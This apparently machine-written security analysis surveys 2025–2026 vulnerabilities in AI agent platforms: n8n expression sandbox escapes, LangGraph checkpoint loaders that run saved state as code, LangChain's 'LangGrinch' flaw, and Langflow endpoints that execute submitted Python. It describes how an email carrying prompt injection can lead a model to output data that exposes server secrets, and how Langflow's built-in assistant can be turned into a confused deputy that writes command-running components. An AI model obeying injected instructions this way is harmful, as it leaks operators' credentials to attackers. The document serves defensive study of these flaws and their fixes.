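The paper states that nobody had individually tested 46 of the 47 types, so those are not confirmed exploits, and their classification relies on reading the specification. Many could hardly matter. An `export` declaration, for instance, can't appear inside an expression, and a literal number contains no name to rewrite. The paper rates only two of the 47 as critical and four as high, with ten medium and 31 low. A rewriter could skip dozens of these types and still be safe, although Cohen and Fogel advise treating any coverage below 100% as a sign of exposure.

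A type can also appear in the rewriter's code and still be unsafe. While testing the February fix in July 2026, the firm Security Joes found that the rewriter had a branch for arrow functions that did nothing (The Hacker News, 2026). If the body of an arrow function was a single bare name, the rewriter left that name unchanged. A tool that counted the types mentioned in the source code could have marked arrow functions as handled. Cohen and Fogel leave arrow functions out of their 25, but they don't name them among the critical or high-risk types either, although their paper appeared two months after the disclosure.

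The July exploit needed a second gap: the check on property names did not inspect names passed as arguments to built-in functions. Pillar had used the same kind of gap on Christmas Eve, and Cohen's February post had listed the family of functions involved. The exploit also reached the `process` object again, so February's block on that name evidently did not cover every position where it could appear. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-72765*, lists 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 as the fixed versions.

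Language models make this kind of search faster. Cohen and Fogel found the spread escape by having one write candidate expressions for each unhandled type and running them against the sandbox. This seems to conflict with their statement that the other 46 types were untested, but they may mean that nobody followed those types up by hand. They estimate that covering all 47 takes hours instead of months. The paper doesn't name the model or report how many candidates it wrote, but the estimate is believable because the list of types is short and a program can check whether an expression has escaped.

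n8n's developers could use the same method, generating expressions for all 72 types and running them before every release. Security Joes noted that n8n's tests covered neither of the two gaps it had used.

### A form that evaluated a name twice

On the day they found the spread escape, Pillar's researchers also found CVE-2026-27493, a flaw in n8n's forms that attackers could exploit without an account. Anyone with a form's web address can fill it in.

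Suppose the shop has a form with two pages. The first asks for the customer's name and the second displays this:

```
Thank you, {{ Name }}!
```

If the customer entered "Ada", n8n replaced the expression with her name and the page became "Thank you, Ada!". n8n then scanned the finished page for expressions and evaluated any it found. Usually there were none, but a customer who gave their name as `{{ 2 + 3 }}` would have seen "Thank you, 5!", because this second pass ran the submitted text as code.

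Each pass is safe on its own, so someone reviewing either function separately would find nothing wrong with it. The first inserts the name as plain text and never evaluates it, and the second would be harmless on a page that only the workflow's author had written.

Even in a perfect sandbox, the injected expression could read workflow data and environment variables, the settings that a server passes to its programs. To run commands on the server, the attacker also needed a sandbox escape, which the spread provided in the same versions.

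Cohen and Fogel rate the flaw's severity at 9.5, which counts as critical, while n8n's own bulletin rated it "High" and other flaws "Critical". The preconditions may explain some of the difference. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27493* (2026), the form must insert a value from an unauthenticated visitor, and the field's value must begin with an equals sign. A vulnerable version of n8n was therefore open to this attack only if someone had built a suitable form.

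n8n's developers removed the second pass. They could have tried to escape braces in submitted names, but OWASP's objections to escaping in SQL apply here too, and the forms lost no features because the first pass had already evaluated everything the author wrote.

GitLab calls the flaw a "second-order" injection, a term from SQL for input that is harmless when it arrives and runs only when a later operation processes it. The flaw is even more similar to server-side template injection, in which a web application pastes a visitor's text into a page template before evaluating the template. Both can be fixed by evaluating the author's template once and treating the submitted text only as a value. This works because the person submitting the text has no reason to write expressions. It doesn't prevent the spread escape, where the attacker is an author who is expected to write them.

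Cohen and Fogel see the form flaw as a case of a broader problem they call trust laundering. Each step in a workflow treats its input as no less trustworthy than its own surroundings, and the data loses any record of where it came from. In their example, a support form feeds a step that adds information to the request. Another step formats a reply, and the last sends it with the company's stored credentials, though no one ever decided to give a stranger's text that much influence.

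The term describes the form flaw well but fits the paper's longer attack less well, because there the attacker already runs code on the server and can alter the stored credentials directly, without relying on any step that treats data as safer than it is. Taint tracking is an established countermeasure to the underlying problem. A program labels outside data and keeps the label attached until the data has been checked. A workflow platform would have to carry the label through every JavaScript expression, and its designers would have to decide how to handle text that a language model has summarised, which Cohen and Fogel leave for future work.

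### Whether blocklist sandboxes can be fixed

Cohen and Fogel conclude that this type of sandbox is "unfixable". Their argument uses the idea of a weird machine, which Bratus, Shapiro and colleagues developed for lower-level software. Software that handles its input imperfectly can behave like a computer its designers never intended to build, which the attacker programs through that input. In an expression sandbox, the attacker's instructions are the parts of the language the defender overlooked. Each revision of JavaScript can add more that the defender's list doesn't cover.

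The paper's evidence is a series of sandbox failures, first in n8n and then in older products. The paper calls this evidence proof, but it has no theorem about sandboxes.

Every piece of syntax in these escapes is older than n8n, which first appeared in 2019, so the claim about a growing language is the weakest part of the argument. The `with` statement dates from the 1990s. JavaScript acquired backtick strings, arrow functions and spread syntax in 2015, and extended spread syntax to objects in 2018. The developers had an incomplete list of syntax that already existed. The function that Pillar used to load modules dates from 2024, but it was a change to Node.js, not to the language's syntax.

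The older products also failed in different ways. Java's SecurityManager required the standard libraries to check a permission before they opened a file or a network connection. Oracle deprecated it in 2021. Cohen and Fogel say this was because such checks cannot be made sound, but the official proposal put more emphasis on the feature's rare use on servers and the work of maintaining it. SecurityManager is a poor precedent for the narrower claim about syntax trees.

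vm2, once the most popular sandbox for Node.js, is more relevant. It did not rely on rewriting syntax. It wrapped the objects that passed between the sandbox and the rest of the program. Researchers kept finding objects that got through unwrapped, and the maintainers gave up on it in 2023. They later revived it, and researchers broke it again in 2026. An advisory in OSV about Flowise, which used vm2 by default, observes that running untrusted code in the same Node.js process makes isolation "inherently difficult".

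Jinja2, a template language for Python that the workflow platform Airflow uses, has a sandbox that blocks dangerous attributes while a template runs. In 2024 its maintainers fixed an escape that reached a text-formatting function indirectly. In 2025 they fixed another, which used one of Jinja2's own filters to fetch an attribute by name. This second escape closely resembles the Christmas Eve bypass in n8n, where the check also covered one way of accessing a property but missed a function that could access the same property.

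In all these products, the untrusted code shared a process with objects it was not meant to reach, and one leaked reference was enough to bypass the restrictions. This explains these failures better than the growth of the language does, and it also applies to sandboxes that don't check syntax.

More n8n vulnerabilities followed the paper's three rounds. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* describes another bypass of the property checks. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes an expression that could replace a built-in function the engine used to generate code, so that later expressions compiled with the attacker's code inside them. With the arrow-function flaw and one more disclosed in September, n8n's expression engine accumulated at least eight CVE numbers in under nine months. Some of that reflects attention, since researchers tend to examine a product more closely once somebody has broken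 it. The record doesn't prove that a correct sandbox is impossible, but it gives operators deciding whether to let strangers write expressions a good reason not to rely on such a sandbox alone.

### Allowlists and separate processes

One of the two changes Cohen and Fogel recommend is to replace the blocklist with an allowlist of syntax. The main change to n8n's rewriter would be small. It would raise an error for any unlisted node type instead of letting it through. The spread escape would then have failed with an error, and new JavaScript features would stay unavailable until someone had reviewed them. Some existing workflows would stop working, which is presumably why a platform with many users would hesitate to make the change.

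An allowlist can fail if it doesn't check everything or if it mishandles what it permits. According to a September entry in GCVE (2026), the medical-imaging library MONAI had an allowlist that checked only the names in a Python expression, so an attacker could bypass it with an expression built from constants and attributes, with no names. In n8n, arrow functions are so common that an allowlist would probably have to include them, and the faulty branch would have remained exploitable. Cohen and Fogel's own table of broken sandboxes includes the library expr-eval, which they class as an allowlist evaluator.

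The paper therefore treats the allowlist as an extra layer and runtime isolation as the minimum. Isolation is meant to keep expressions from reaching the main server process, whatever syntax the attacker uses. But the paper uses the term for several arrangements that offer different levels of protection. With a separate process, the operating system blocks access to other processes' memory. A V8 isolate, named after the JavaScript engine in Node.js, has its own memory and objects but runs inside the same operating-system process as the host. The paper's main argument, that decades of work have hardened the operating system's kernel, applies only to the separate process.

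Even a separate process may not contain an attack if it has the same permissions as the main server. n8n runs the code in its JavaScript step through a component called a task runner. In February 2026 its developers fixed a flaw that let code escape the task runner's sandbox. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026), an attacker could take over the whole n8n host if it used internal runners, which are the default. With external runners, the attacker might only reach other tasks on the same runner. An internal runner is a separate process, but n8n starts it on the same machine and under the same user account as the main server. An external runner limits the damage because it keeps the attacker away from that server.

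Zapier, a commercial automation service, runs its users' code steps in AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that gives each function an isolated environment. In 2022 the security firm Zenity found that everyone in a Zapier account shared one of these environments, so one user could interfere with a colleague's code. Zapier then gave each user a separate environment. Cohen and Fogel count this in favour of isolation, since nobody broke out of Lambda itself. That is fair, but Lambda's isolation did not protect colleagues who shared an environment from each other.

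### What n8n has changed since March 2026

Cohen and Fogel describe n8n as it stood in March 2026, when it still relied on the rewriter. By the time their paper appeared in September, the default had changed to a new engine, `vm`, which evaluates expressions in a V8 isolate. According to the documentation reproduced in Socket's May package listing, *@n8n/expression-runtime*, the isolate has a limit of 128 MB of memory and five seconds per expression, and no access to Node.js functions. The old syntax checks remain as an additional layer, but an attacker who gets past them is still inside the isolate, where the real `process` object does not exist.

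According to n8n's *Expression engine*, `vm` is the default engine on the server from version 2.35.0, and from 1.123.73 in the older series. n8n's *Changelog* dates version 2.35 to 18 August. The old engine, now called `legacy`, is deprecated, but an administrator can still select it. n8n plans to remove it in a future version, but *v3.0 Breaking changes* does not list its removal.

The isolate has already had a flaw. Workflow data has to pass between the isolate and the main process, and before July 2026 an expression could exploit the way the engine fetched array elements to reach one of the host's built-in objects. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes the effect as prototype pollution, in which an attacker alters an object from which others inherit their behaviour. Here the object is in the main n8n process, and altering it can make the server fail. The advisory rates the severity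 at 8.1 but records no command execution or loss of confidential data. CVE-2026-86083, the flaw in code generation, did not affect the `vm` engine. This early evidence suggests that isolation has reduced the harm a flaw can do, although researchers have had much less time to attack the new engine than the old one.

When an author previews an expression, the editor runs it in the author's browser, where `legacy` is still the default engine. Since version 2.41.0, administrators have been able to switch to an isolated engine called `quickjs`, which n8n strongly recommends. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in September, in which an expression could replace the sanitiser meant to check it. An author could store such an expression in a workflow, and it would run in the browser of another user who opened the preview.

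Another new option, off by default, lets n8n evaluate simple expressions directly if they use only a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values. All other expressions still go to the ordinary engine, so the option doesn't restrict what an attacker can write. The similar allowlist that Cohen and Fogel propose would reject those expressions.

Double evaluation also remains possible through n8n's `$evaluateExpression()` function, which evaluates text as an expression. Version 3.0 removes the function from the JavaScript step but keeps it in expression fields. An author who passes a customer's message to it recreates the flaw in the form, though with the `vm` engine the customer's code would at least start inside the isolate.

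## Saved state that runs as code when loaded

Several agent frameworks have saved their state in formats that can specify a function, and their loaders have called that function. A workflow author who types an expression into n8n expects the server to run it, but a checkpoint is supposed to only record a workflow's progress.

LangGraph, a framework for multi-step agents from the company behind LangChain, can save a checkpoint after every step. According to LangChain's documentation, this lets people approve steps, conversations keep their memory, and workflows recover from a crash or replay from an earlier point. Each checkpoint holds the workflow's current values and the name of the next step.

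### How loading can call a function

JSON has only a few types, such as text, numbers, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values). Python programs use many more. The shop might store a refund as a `Decimal`, Python's type for exact amounts of money. To save it, a framework can write down the module that defines the type, the type's name and the value to build it from:

```
decimal, Decimal, "900.00"
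```

To load a saved `Decimal`, the framework imports the module `decimal`, looks up `Decimal` and calls it with the text "900.00". Python uses the same syntax to build an object and to call a function, so the same loading code can do either. If the loader accepts any module and name, whoever wrote the saved data decides which function runs and with what argument. They could choose a function from Python's standard library that runs operating-system commands.

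LangGraph's loader could run saved state as code. The framework saves most checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format similar to JSON that lets programs define their own types. LangGraph defined a type that stored a module, a name and an argument, and the loader did not restrict these values (CVE-2026-28277).

LangGraph's advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), calls this a "post-exploitation" issue. It assumes an attacker must first gain write access to the stored checkpoints, which would already be a serious incident. But the researcher who reported the flaw had also found a way to reach the loader without write access.

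### A false row in the query results

That route, which Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, describes for the security firm Check Point, begins with an SQL injection (CVE-2025-67644). The injection was in the component that stores LangGraph's checkpoints in SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file. Each checkpoint has metadata, such as a user's name, and an application can ask for only the checkpoints that match a filter. For a filter that selects the user alice, LangGraph built a condition like this one, slightly simplified:

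```
json_extract(metadata, '$.user_id') = ?
```

LangGraph passed the value `alice` through a placeholder, as OWASP recommends, but it pasted the key `user_id` into the query, as OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) explains. A key that contained a quotation mark could therefore end the string early and continue as SQL. The key is part of an ordinary string, not a column name, so LangGraph could have passed that string to SQLite through a second placeholder.

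SQL's `UNION` operator appends the results of a second query to those of the first, and the second query can consist entirely of made-up values. An attacker could therefore make the database return a checkpoint that was not in any table. LangGraph loaded every row it received, and the loader called whatever function the false row specified. A request for the history was enough to trigger this, so the attacker didn't have to write to the database or wait for a workflow to resume.

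The attack worked only if a team hosted LangGraph itself, used the SQLite component, and ran an application that offered the history function, `get_state_history()`, and let users choose the filter's keys. Letting users choose only the values was safe. LangChain's hosted service, LangSmith Deployment, was not vulnerable, because it runs PostgreSQL and customers can't substitute another checkpoint component. LangChain's documentation recommends SQLite for development and PostgreSQL for production, so the vulnerable combination was probably uncommon on public servers.

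The SQL advisory also argues that users who can choose filter keys "likely already have legitimate access to query the checkpoint database". This is hard to accept given the advisory's own example of vulnerable code, in which a web endpoint takes the filter field's name directly from the request. A customer who is allowed to search their own chat history is not normally allowed to read other customers' histories, let alone run commands on the server.

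The severity scores are low for a similar reason. The SQL injection is rated 7.3, assuming a local attacker, and the loader is rated 6.8, assuming an attacker with high privileges. Each score is reasonable for its flaw on its own, but neither measures the severity of the chain, which needs only a request to an exposed history function.

### Patches for the chain

Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQL injection on 10 December, in version 3.0.1 of `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite`, which broke the chain. The release also used SQL placeholders for some integer settings, such as the maximum number of rows. Python doesn't enforce declared types when a program runs, so text could have arrived where LangGraph expected a number.

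The loader had no allowlist of types until 5 March 2026, when LangGraph 1.0.10 and its companion package `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 introduced one. An operator has to turn it on by setting `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true. Otherwise, according to LangChain's reference page *allowed_msgpack_modules*, the loader logs a warning about an unregistered type and rebuilds it anyway. In the LangChain forum thread *How to register type in langgraph*, the user sog quotes the warning, which includes the sentence "This will be blocked in a future version."

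GCVE's entry nevertheless lists 1.0.10 as the fixed version. A scanner that relies on that entry would pass a server whose loader still accepts any type. The CVE record in OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) states that no known patch is public. This is out of date, but it describes a default installation better than GCVE's entry does. Operators should check the setting as well as the version number.

Porat also reported a similar flaw in the component for Redis, another kind of database (CVE-2026-27022), and calls it SQL injection. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-27022 Detail* (2026), more precisely identifies the package as a JavaScript one and the query language as RediSearch, which has its own syntax. The package inserted both the keys and the values of a filter into the query without escaping them, so an application was exposed even if it fixed the keys and let users type only the values.

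The documented effect also differs. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-27022*, which reproduces the advisory, an attacker could add an "or" to the query and read other users' saved conversations. That page describes no way to add a false checkpoint, so this flaw should not be counted as a second route to code execution. LangChain's fix, released in version 1.0.2 on 20 February 2026, escapes special characters. The advisory also suggests an allowlist of filter keys.

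### A reserved key in ordinary data

In December 2025 Porat reported another flaw, this time in LangChain's core library, and named it LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664). Here the attacker doesn't need access to stored data, because the framework itself saves the attacker's data.

LangChain saves its own objects, such as messages, as dictionaries with the key `lc`. The loader rebuilds an object wherever it finds that key. But data from other sources can also contain an `lc` key. The saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, failed to mark such dictionaries as plain data, so the loader treated them as LangChain objects.

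A model's output can contain the `lc` key. Suppose the shop's agent reads an email with injected instructions. LangChain keeps extra details from the model's provider in the reply's `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata` fields, which can hold nested dictionaries. According to OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), prompt injection can control these fields. If the email gets the model to put a dictionary with an `lc` key there, LangChain saves the dictionary unmarked when it streams or logs the reply. When LangChain later loads that record, it builds the object the email described.

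An application can be vulnerable even if its developer never called a loading function. Cyata (2025), the security firm for which Porat found the flaw, counts 12 affected uses of LangChain, including message history, caches and an older version of event streaming, and several of them save and load data internally. The attack works only if the model puts the attacker's data in a structured field. If the model writes the same characters in the text of its reply, they are saved and loaded as a string. Cyata doesn't report how often an attacker can get a model to fill in the field as intended.

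The loader recognised a type of object called a secret, which contained the name of an environment variable, and replaced it with the variable's value. Servers often keep passwords and API keys in environment variables, and this feature was on by default until the patch. If the application displayed the loaded data or passed it to the model, the attacker might be able to read these values. Cyata also found a way to get a secret out without seeing any output. A class for connecting to Amazon's model service sent a network request as soon as the loader created an instance of it, and the attacker could choose the address and have the request include the secret.

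### Exposed secrets or code execution

Sources disagree about how far an attacker could go from there. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that the flaw "allows remote attackers to achieve arbitrary code execution". Cyata looked for code execution but reports only an indirect route. The loader built only classes on an allowlist, and most of those do nothing harmful when built. One was a prompt template that could use Jinja2, and rendering a Jinja2 template can run Python. But the application had to render the template in a separate call after loading it. Cyata suspected that a more direct route existed but had not confirmed one.

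The two accounts therefore assume different applications. Secrets are exposed only if the application loads the hostile data with the old default setting and the secret can leave through visible output or a class that makes a network request. Code execution requires the application to load a template and then use it.

Red Hat's severity score fits Cyata's account better. Red Hat rated the effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none, but an attacker who can run any code on a server can usually also alter its files and shut it down. Red Hat's short description also makes a weaker claim than its statement, describing the flaw as "potentially leading to" code execution. The evidence suggests that the flaw generally exposes secrets and may allow code execution in some applications. The score of 9.3 is reasonable even if the flaw only exposes secrets, since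 a stolen key may give access to many other systems.

LangGraph had a related flaw that did run code directly (CVE-2025-64439). It normally saved state in msgpack, but fell back to a JSON format when some malformed Unicode characters made msgpack fail. The JSON format had its own version of the reserved key, and its loader would call any function named in the data. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5*, published seven weeks before the LangGrinch advisory, explains that an attacker only had to get suitable data into the workflow's ordinary state. Version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint package fixed the flaw. The reserved key was equally easy to imitate in both products, and the main difference was what each loader would build.

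LangChain fixed LangGrinch in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core library. The saving functions now wrap any dictionary that contains `lc`, so the loader returns it as a dictionary. By default, the loader now also builds objects from fewer classes, doesn't read secrets from the environment and rejects Jinja2 templates.

In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reported that older LangChain features, including message history, still set the loader to accept every class on the broad list instead of using the new defaults. A faulty check for secrets also left some dictionaries unwrapped. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed both problems. Applications that reduced user input to a plain string before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed.

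### Java and pickle

Programmers have known for years that loading data can run code. A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can make the loader import and call a function, and Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. LangGraph's msgpack type added the same ability to msgpack, which does not have it by default.

LangGraph also used pickle itself in its cache, which stores the results of steps to avoid repeating them. The cache fell back to pickle when msgpack failed, according to the advisory *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9*. An attacker could exploit this only if the application had caching turned on and the attacker could write to the cache, for instance through a Redis server without a password. Version 4.0.0 of the checkpoint package fixed the flaw.

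Java's built-in serialisation is more restricted. The data names classes, and Java rebuilds objects of those classes, but the data can't directly name a function to call. Attackers instead look for classes already on the server whose code does something useful to an attacker while Java rebuilds the objects, and link several together in a gadget chain. In 2015 Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence published chains that used Apache Commons Collections, a library that many Java servers included. A server with this library was open to attack if it deserialised data from strangers, even if its own code never used the library's dangerous classes.

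As in the Java cases, the danger of LangGrinch depends on which classes are available. Cyata had to search the packages on LangChain's allowlist for a class that had a side effect when instantiated, and found one that made a network request. A new integration can therefore make an unchanged loader more dangerous.

In the classic cases, an attacker sends serialised data to a program that should not have trusted it, whereas an application hit by LangGrinch loads data that it saved itself. This difference affects whether cryptographic signatures help. If a program signed each record when saving it and checked the signature before loading it, the check would have stopped the false SQLite row, which LangGraph had never signed, but not LangGrinch, because LangChain would have signed the hostile dictionary along with the rest of the message.

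### What safer formats leave open

The most thorough fix is a data-only format, whose loader returns only text, numbers, lists and dictionaries. The application's own code then builds any other objects it needs, so the saved data can't determine which function runs. Using JSON does not guarantee this. Porat wrote on 11 June 2026 that LangGraph's JSON loader did not lead to code execution. Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) reported that the loader could allow code execution if an attacker could alter stored checkpoints. The loader still rebuilt Python objects from JSON, and version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint package narrowed which objects it would rebuild, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026).

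A type allowlist is easier to add to an existing framework. In strict mode, LangGraph's msgpack loader rebuilds only a fixed set of simple types, such as dates and `Decimal` numbers, and the types that the developer declared for the workflow's state. A function that runs commands isn't on the list, so it doesn't load. LangGraph works out the declared types from the workflow definition, so developers don't have to list them all by hand. However, some checkpoint components can't receive the list, and LangGraph may then only log a warning and continue without it. A developer who supplies a custom loading function can also bypass the list.

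Using a data-only format doesn't ensure that the text in it is safe for its purpose. LangChain's old `load_prompt` functions build a prompt from a configuration, which may give the path of a template file. The functions accepted any path, including one outside the intended folder (CVE-2026-34070). Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* explains that someone who could influence the configuration could read files on the server, but only those ending in .txt, .json, .yaml or .yml. Many credentials are stored in such files.

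The flaw mattered most for applications that accept prompt configurations from outside, such as visual tools for building agents. LangChain fixed it in version 1.2.22 of the core library, which rejects absolute paths and paths that lead to a parent folder unless the developer explicitly allows them. LangChain also deprecated the functions and plans to remove them in version 2.0.0. A type check could not have prevented this flaw or the one in Semantic Kernel's download function. It also doesn't help when a saved conversation contains injected instructions, because the conversation loads without running anything and the model then reads the instructions again.

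Saved state can also be correctly formed but false. Suppose someone with write access to the shop's checkpoints edits one to show a $900 refund as approved and the payment as the next step. Every value has a permitted type, so strict mode accepts the checkpoint. According to LangChain's documentation, when LangGraph replays a workflow from a checkpoint, it skips the earlier steps because their results are already saved. It would therefore probably not ask for approval again.

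LangGraph also has an official function for editing saved state. The caller can specify which step the edit appears to come from, and this affects which step runs next. If an application lets users call this function without restrictions, they may be able to bypass the approval step without database access.

Signatures would detect a direct change to the stored checkpoint but not an edit made through the official function, because LangGraph would save and sign that edit as usual. An attacker with write access could also restore an older checkpoint with a valid signature, perhaps one from just before the shop paid a refund, and make the workflow pay it again. To prevent that, the payment step has to check a record outside the checkpoint that shows who approved the refund and whether the shop has already paid it.

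## Workflow servers that run flows for the wrong caller

An attacker usually needs database access to alter a LangGraph checkpoint, but a workflow server accepts workflow definitions, called flows, over the network, so an attacker may only have to send one. The visual editor is just one client of the server. Other programs can also call the server's endpoints, which are addresses for saving, building or running a flow, listing saved flows, or uploading a file. At each endpoint, the server has to check who is calling and whether they are allowed to make that request.

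Langflow, an open-source server owned by IBM, has had flaws in most of these functions. Attackers have exploited at least 12 of these flaws, according to *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, an analysis by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity for the security firm VulnCheck.

### Why submitting a flow means running code

Langflow describes a flow in JSON. Each box on the canvas has its own Python code in that JSON, because users can edit a box's code in the browser. A very small flow looks roughly like this:

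```
{"nodes": [{"name": "Find order", "code": "class FindOrder(Component): ..."}],
 "edges": []}
```

To build the flow, the server passes each node's code to `exec` and creates an object from the class the code defines. The researcher who reported CVE-2026-33017 explains on HackerNoon that no sandbox restricted this code, and that Langflow also executed assignments outside the class. Hostile code could therefore run while the server was building the flow, even if the flow would never have worked.

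Anyone allowed to submit a flow to such a server can in effect run Python on it. The same is true of build servers such as Jenkins, which compile and test software. A person who can configure a Jenkins job can usually make it run shell commands, and administrators treat that permission as access to the machine. Jenkins jobs are normally for a company's own developers, but Langflow also lets an owner publish a flow as a chatbot that strangers can use without an account.

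### A login for one endpoint

CVE-2025-3248 was a flaw in the Langflow endpoint that checks whether a component's code is valid. The endpoint passed the code to `exec` without making the caller log in. Security analysts call this missing authentication for a critical function, and the flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8. Langflow's developers fixed it in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login.

That repair was reasonable because only people editing flows needed this endpoint. But the call to `exec` remained, and other endpoints could still reach it.

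One of them builds public flows. Langflow has two build endpoints, one for logged-in editors and one for visitors to a published chatbot. Both accepted an optional field called `data`. In simplified form, they chose what to build like this:

```
definition = data or load_stored_flow(flow_id)
```

If the caller included `data`, the server built the flow defined there instead of loading the one its owner had saved. Only editors need this option, to test changes before saving them, but the public endpoint also accepted it, so a stranger could make the server run their own Python instead of the chatbot (CVE-2026-33017). The attacker only needed a public flow's ID, which appears in the link people share to let others use the chatbot. The attack worked in all six of the researcher's attempts on version 1.7.3.

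Lahav (2026), in *Breaking AI Orchestration, Part 1*, describes apparently the same flaw, found in a different way. Lahav, who works for the security firm Rubrik, first examined Langflow's login system and found it sound, then went through the endpoints that didn't use it. When Lahav typed a short greeting into a public chatbot, the browser sent about 50 kilobytes, because the chat page submitted the whole flow, including the Python in every box. Lahav reported this on 8 February 2026, 17 days before the other researcher's report. It later received a separate number, CVE-2026-48519, so a count of Langflow's CVEs may include this flaw twice.

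### Removing the option

The developers fixed the flaw by deleting the `data` field from the public endpoint. The server now always loads the stored flow, and the visitor supplies only a message. A login requirement would also have stopped the attack, but it would have shut out every visitor to a public chatbot. Scanning submitted code for dangerous names would have given the developers another blocklist to maintain.

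As with a parameterised query, a visitor can fill in a value but can't change the structure, so they can no longer supply their own box. This works without the server needing to identify the visitor. They can still try prompt injection, or send text that a badly written box passes to an interpreter.

The developers removed only that field. SentinelOne's published copy of the patch shows that the endpoint kept another field, `files`, which Lahav had found could be used to feed files from the server's disk to the model (CVE-2026-48520). Lahav's timeline dates the fix for `files` to 15 April, about a month after the fix for `data`. A public endpoint is safer if its developers start with the few fields a visitor needs than if they start with an editor's endpoint and remove the dangerous fields.

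In August 2026 IBM disclosed further routes to code execution. One, CVE-2026-19286, was in a public endpoint through which agents call other agents. According to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), the attack worked only if the owner had turned on this feature and published an agent flow that required no login. Another flaw in the same bulletin let logged-in users bypass a setting that disables custom boxes. This bypass matters because the setting is one of the few ways to let people run flows without letting them write code.

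The public record also initially listed the wrong version of Langflow as fixed. Langflow's release notes for 1.8.2 listed a fix for CVE-2026-33017, and the US National Vulnerability Database treated that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, showed that a published exploit still worked on both the Python package and the official Docker image of 1.8.2. The corrected record, OSV's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version. When Engelberg and Ouzan published their result on 26 March, 1.9.0 existed only as a development build. The stable release came on 14 April, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026).

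### Automatic login as superuser

Login checks don't protect Langflow's endpoints from strangers when `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` is on, because that setting makes every visitor a superuser without a password. It exists for people who run Langflow alone on their own computer, and it was on by default for most of the product's history.

On a server that others can reach, automatic login undoes the 2025 fix. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) describes how an attacker could obtain a superuser token from the automatic login and then use the same code-checking endpoint as in CVE-2025-3248. The login endpoint and the code-checking endpoint each have their own CVE number, and the combination of the two is CVE-2026-9198. The recommended remedy was upgrading to version 1.10.1 or turning off automatic login.

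The upgrade did not end the problem. In October, IBM disclosed CVE-2026-93680, which *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes as an incomplete repair of the same feature. Earlier fixes had made the token expire sooner, but the server still issued one to any requester. The shorter lifetime gives little protection because an attacker can request another token and needs only moments to run code.

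KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that this flaw and CVE-2026-110186, which lets a stranger run code, affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Both score 9.8, and only version 1.13.0 fixes them. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) also gives 1.13.0 as the fix. Operators who relied on automatic login need to set up a password before they upgrade. On 3 November KIberblick knew of no attacks using either flaw, although a public testing tool for the login bypass already existed.

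The same IBM bulletin lists a flaw in Langflow's built-in assistant, a model that helps users build flows. Someone with a low-privilege account could use the assistant as a confused deputy by getting it to write and submit a component containing operating-system commands (CVE-2026-110193).

### What attackers did to decoy servers

The cloud-security firm Sysdig has the most detailed record of attacks on the public build endpoint. Within hours of the advisory for CVE-2026-33017, its researchers set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do. The honeypots ran vulnerable copies of Langflow across several cloud providers and regions.

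Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the advisory to 20:05 UTC on 17 March and the first attack to 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later. Sysdig found no public exploit code that predated the attack. The advisory named the endpoint and explained the cause, which apparently gave attackers enough detail to write their own exploit. The fix had also been visible in Langflow's public source code for a week, so some attackers may have had longer to prepare.

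Attacks on the decoys came from six IP addresses within 48 hours. Four addresses sent an identical test to see whether the server would run a command, and Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled all four. The other two used their own scripts and sent the data they collected to one shared server, which suggests that a single operator controlled both. There may therefore have been only two attackers.

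Almost 25 hours after the advisory, the more thorough of the attackers began copying the server's environment variables, looking for databases and configuration files, and reading files containing application secrets. Sysdig's headline, that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", therefore describes the first probe better than the first theft. The stolen data came from decoys, so it shows what attackers look for on a Langflow server, but not how many real organisations lost keys or how much further access attackers gained with them.

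Prompt patching could not have closed this gap because the stable release of 1.9.0 came 28 days after the advisory. By comparison, Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to install a patch at about 20 days. Before the stable release, operators could block the endpoint, switch off public flows or install a development build.

VulnCheck's decoys recorded longer intrusions. One attacker installed a program that collects credentials, and another mined cryptocurrency, disabled the machine's audit log and began scanning for other targets. Reiter and colleagues count more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three flaws on the decoys (CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027). Automated tools attack the same machine repeatedly, so this count measures attack activity rather than the number of victims.

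The figure of about 7,000 servers also needs care, because two sources use it to count different things. Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, writes of roughly 7,000 servers "under attack" through CVE-2026-33017. Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* gives the same number for all Langflow servers reachable from the internet. The second meaning is more plausible, especially as Reiter and colleagues could see only hundreds of still-vulnerable servers.

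### Dates in CISA's catalogue

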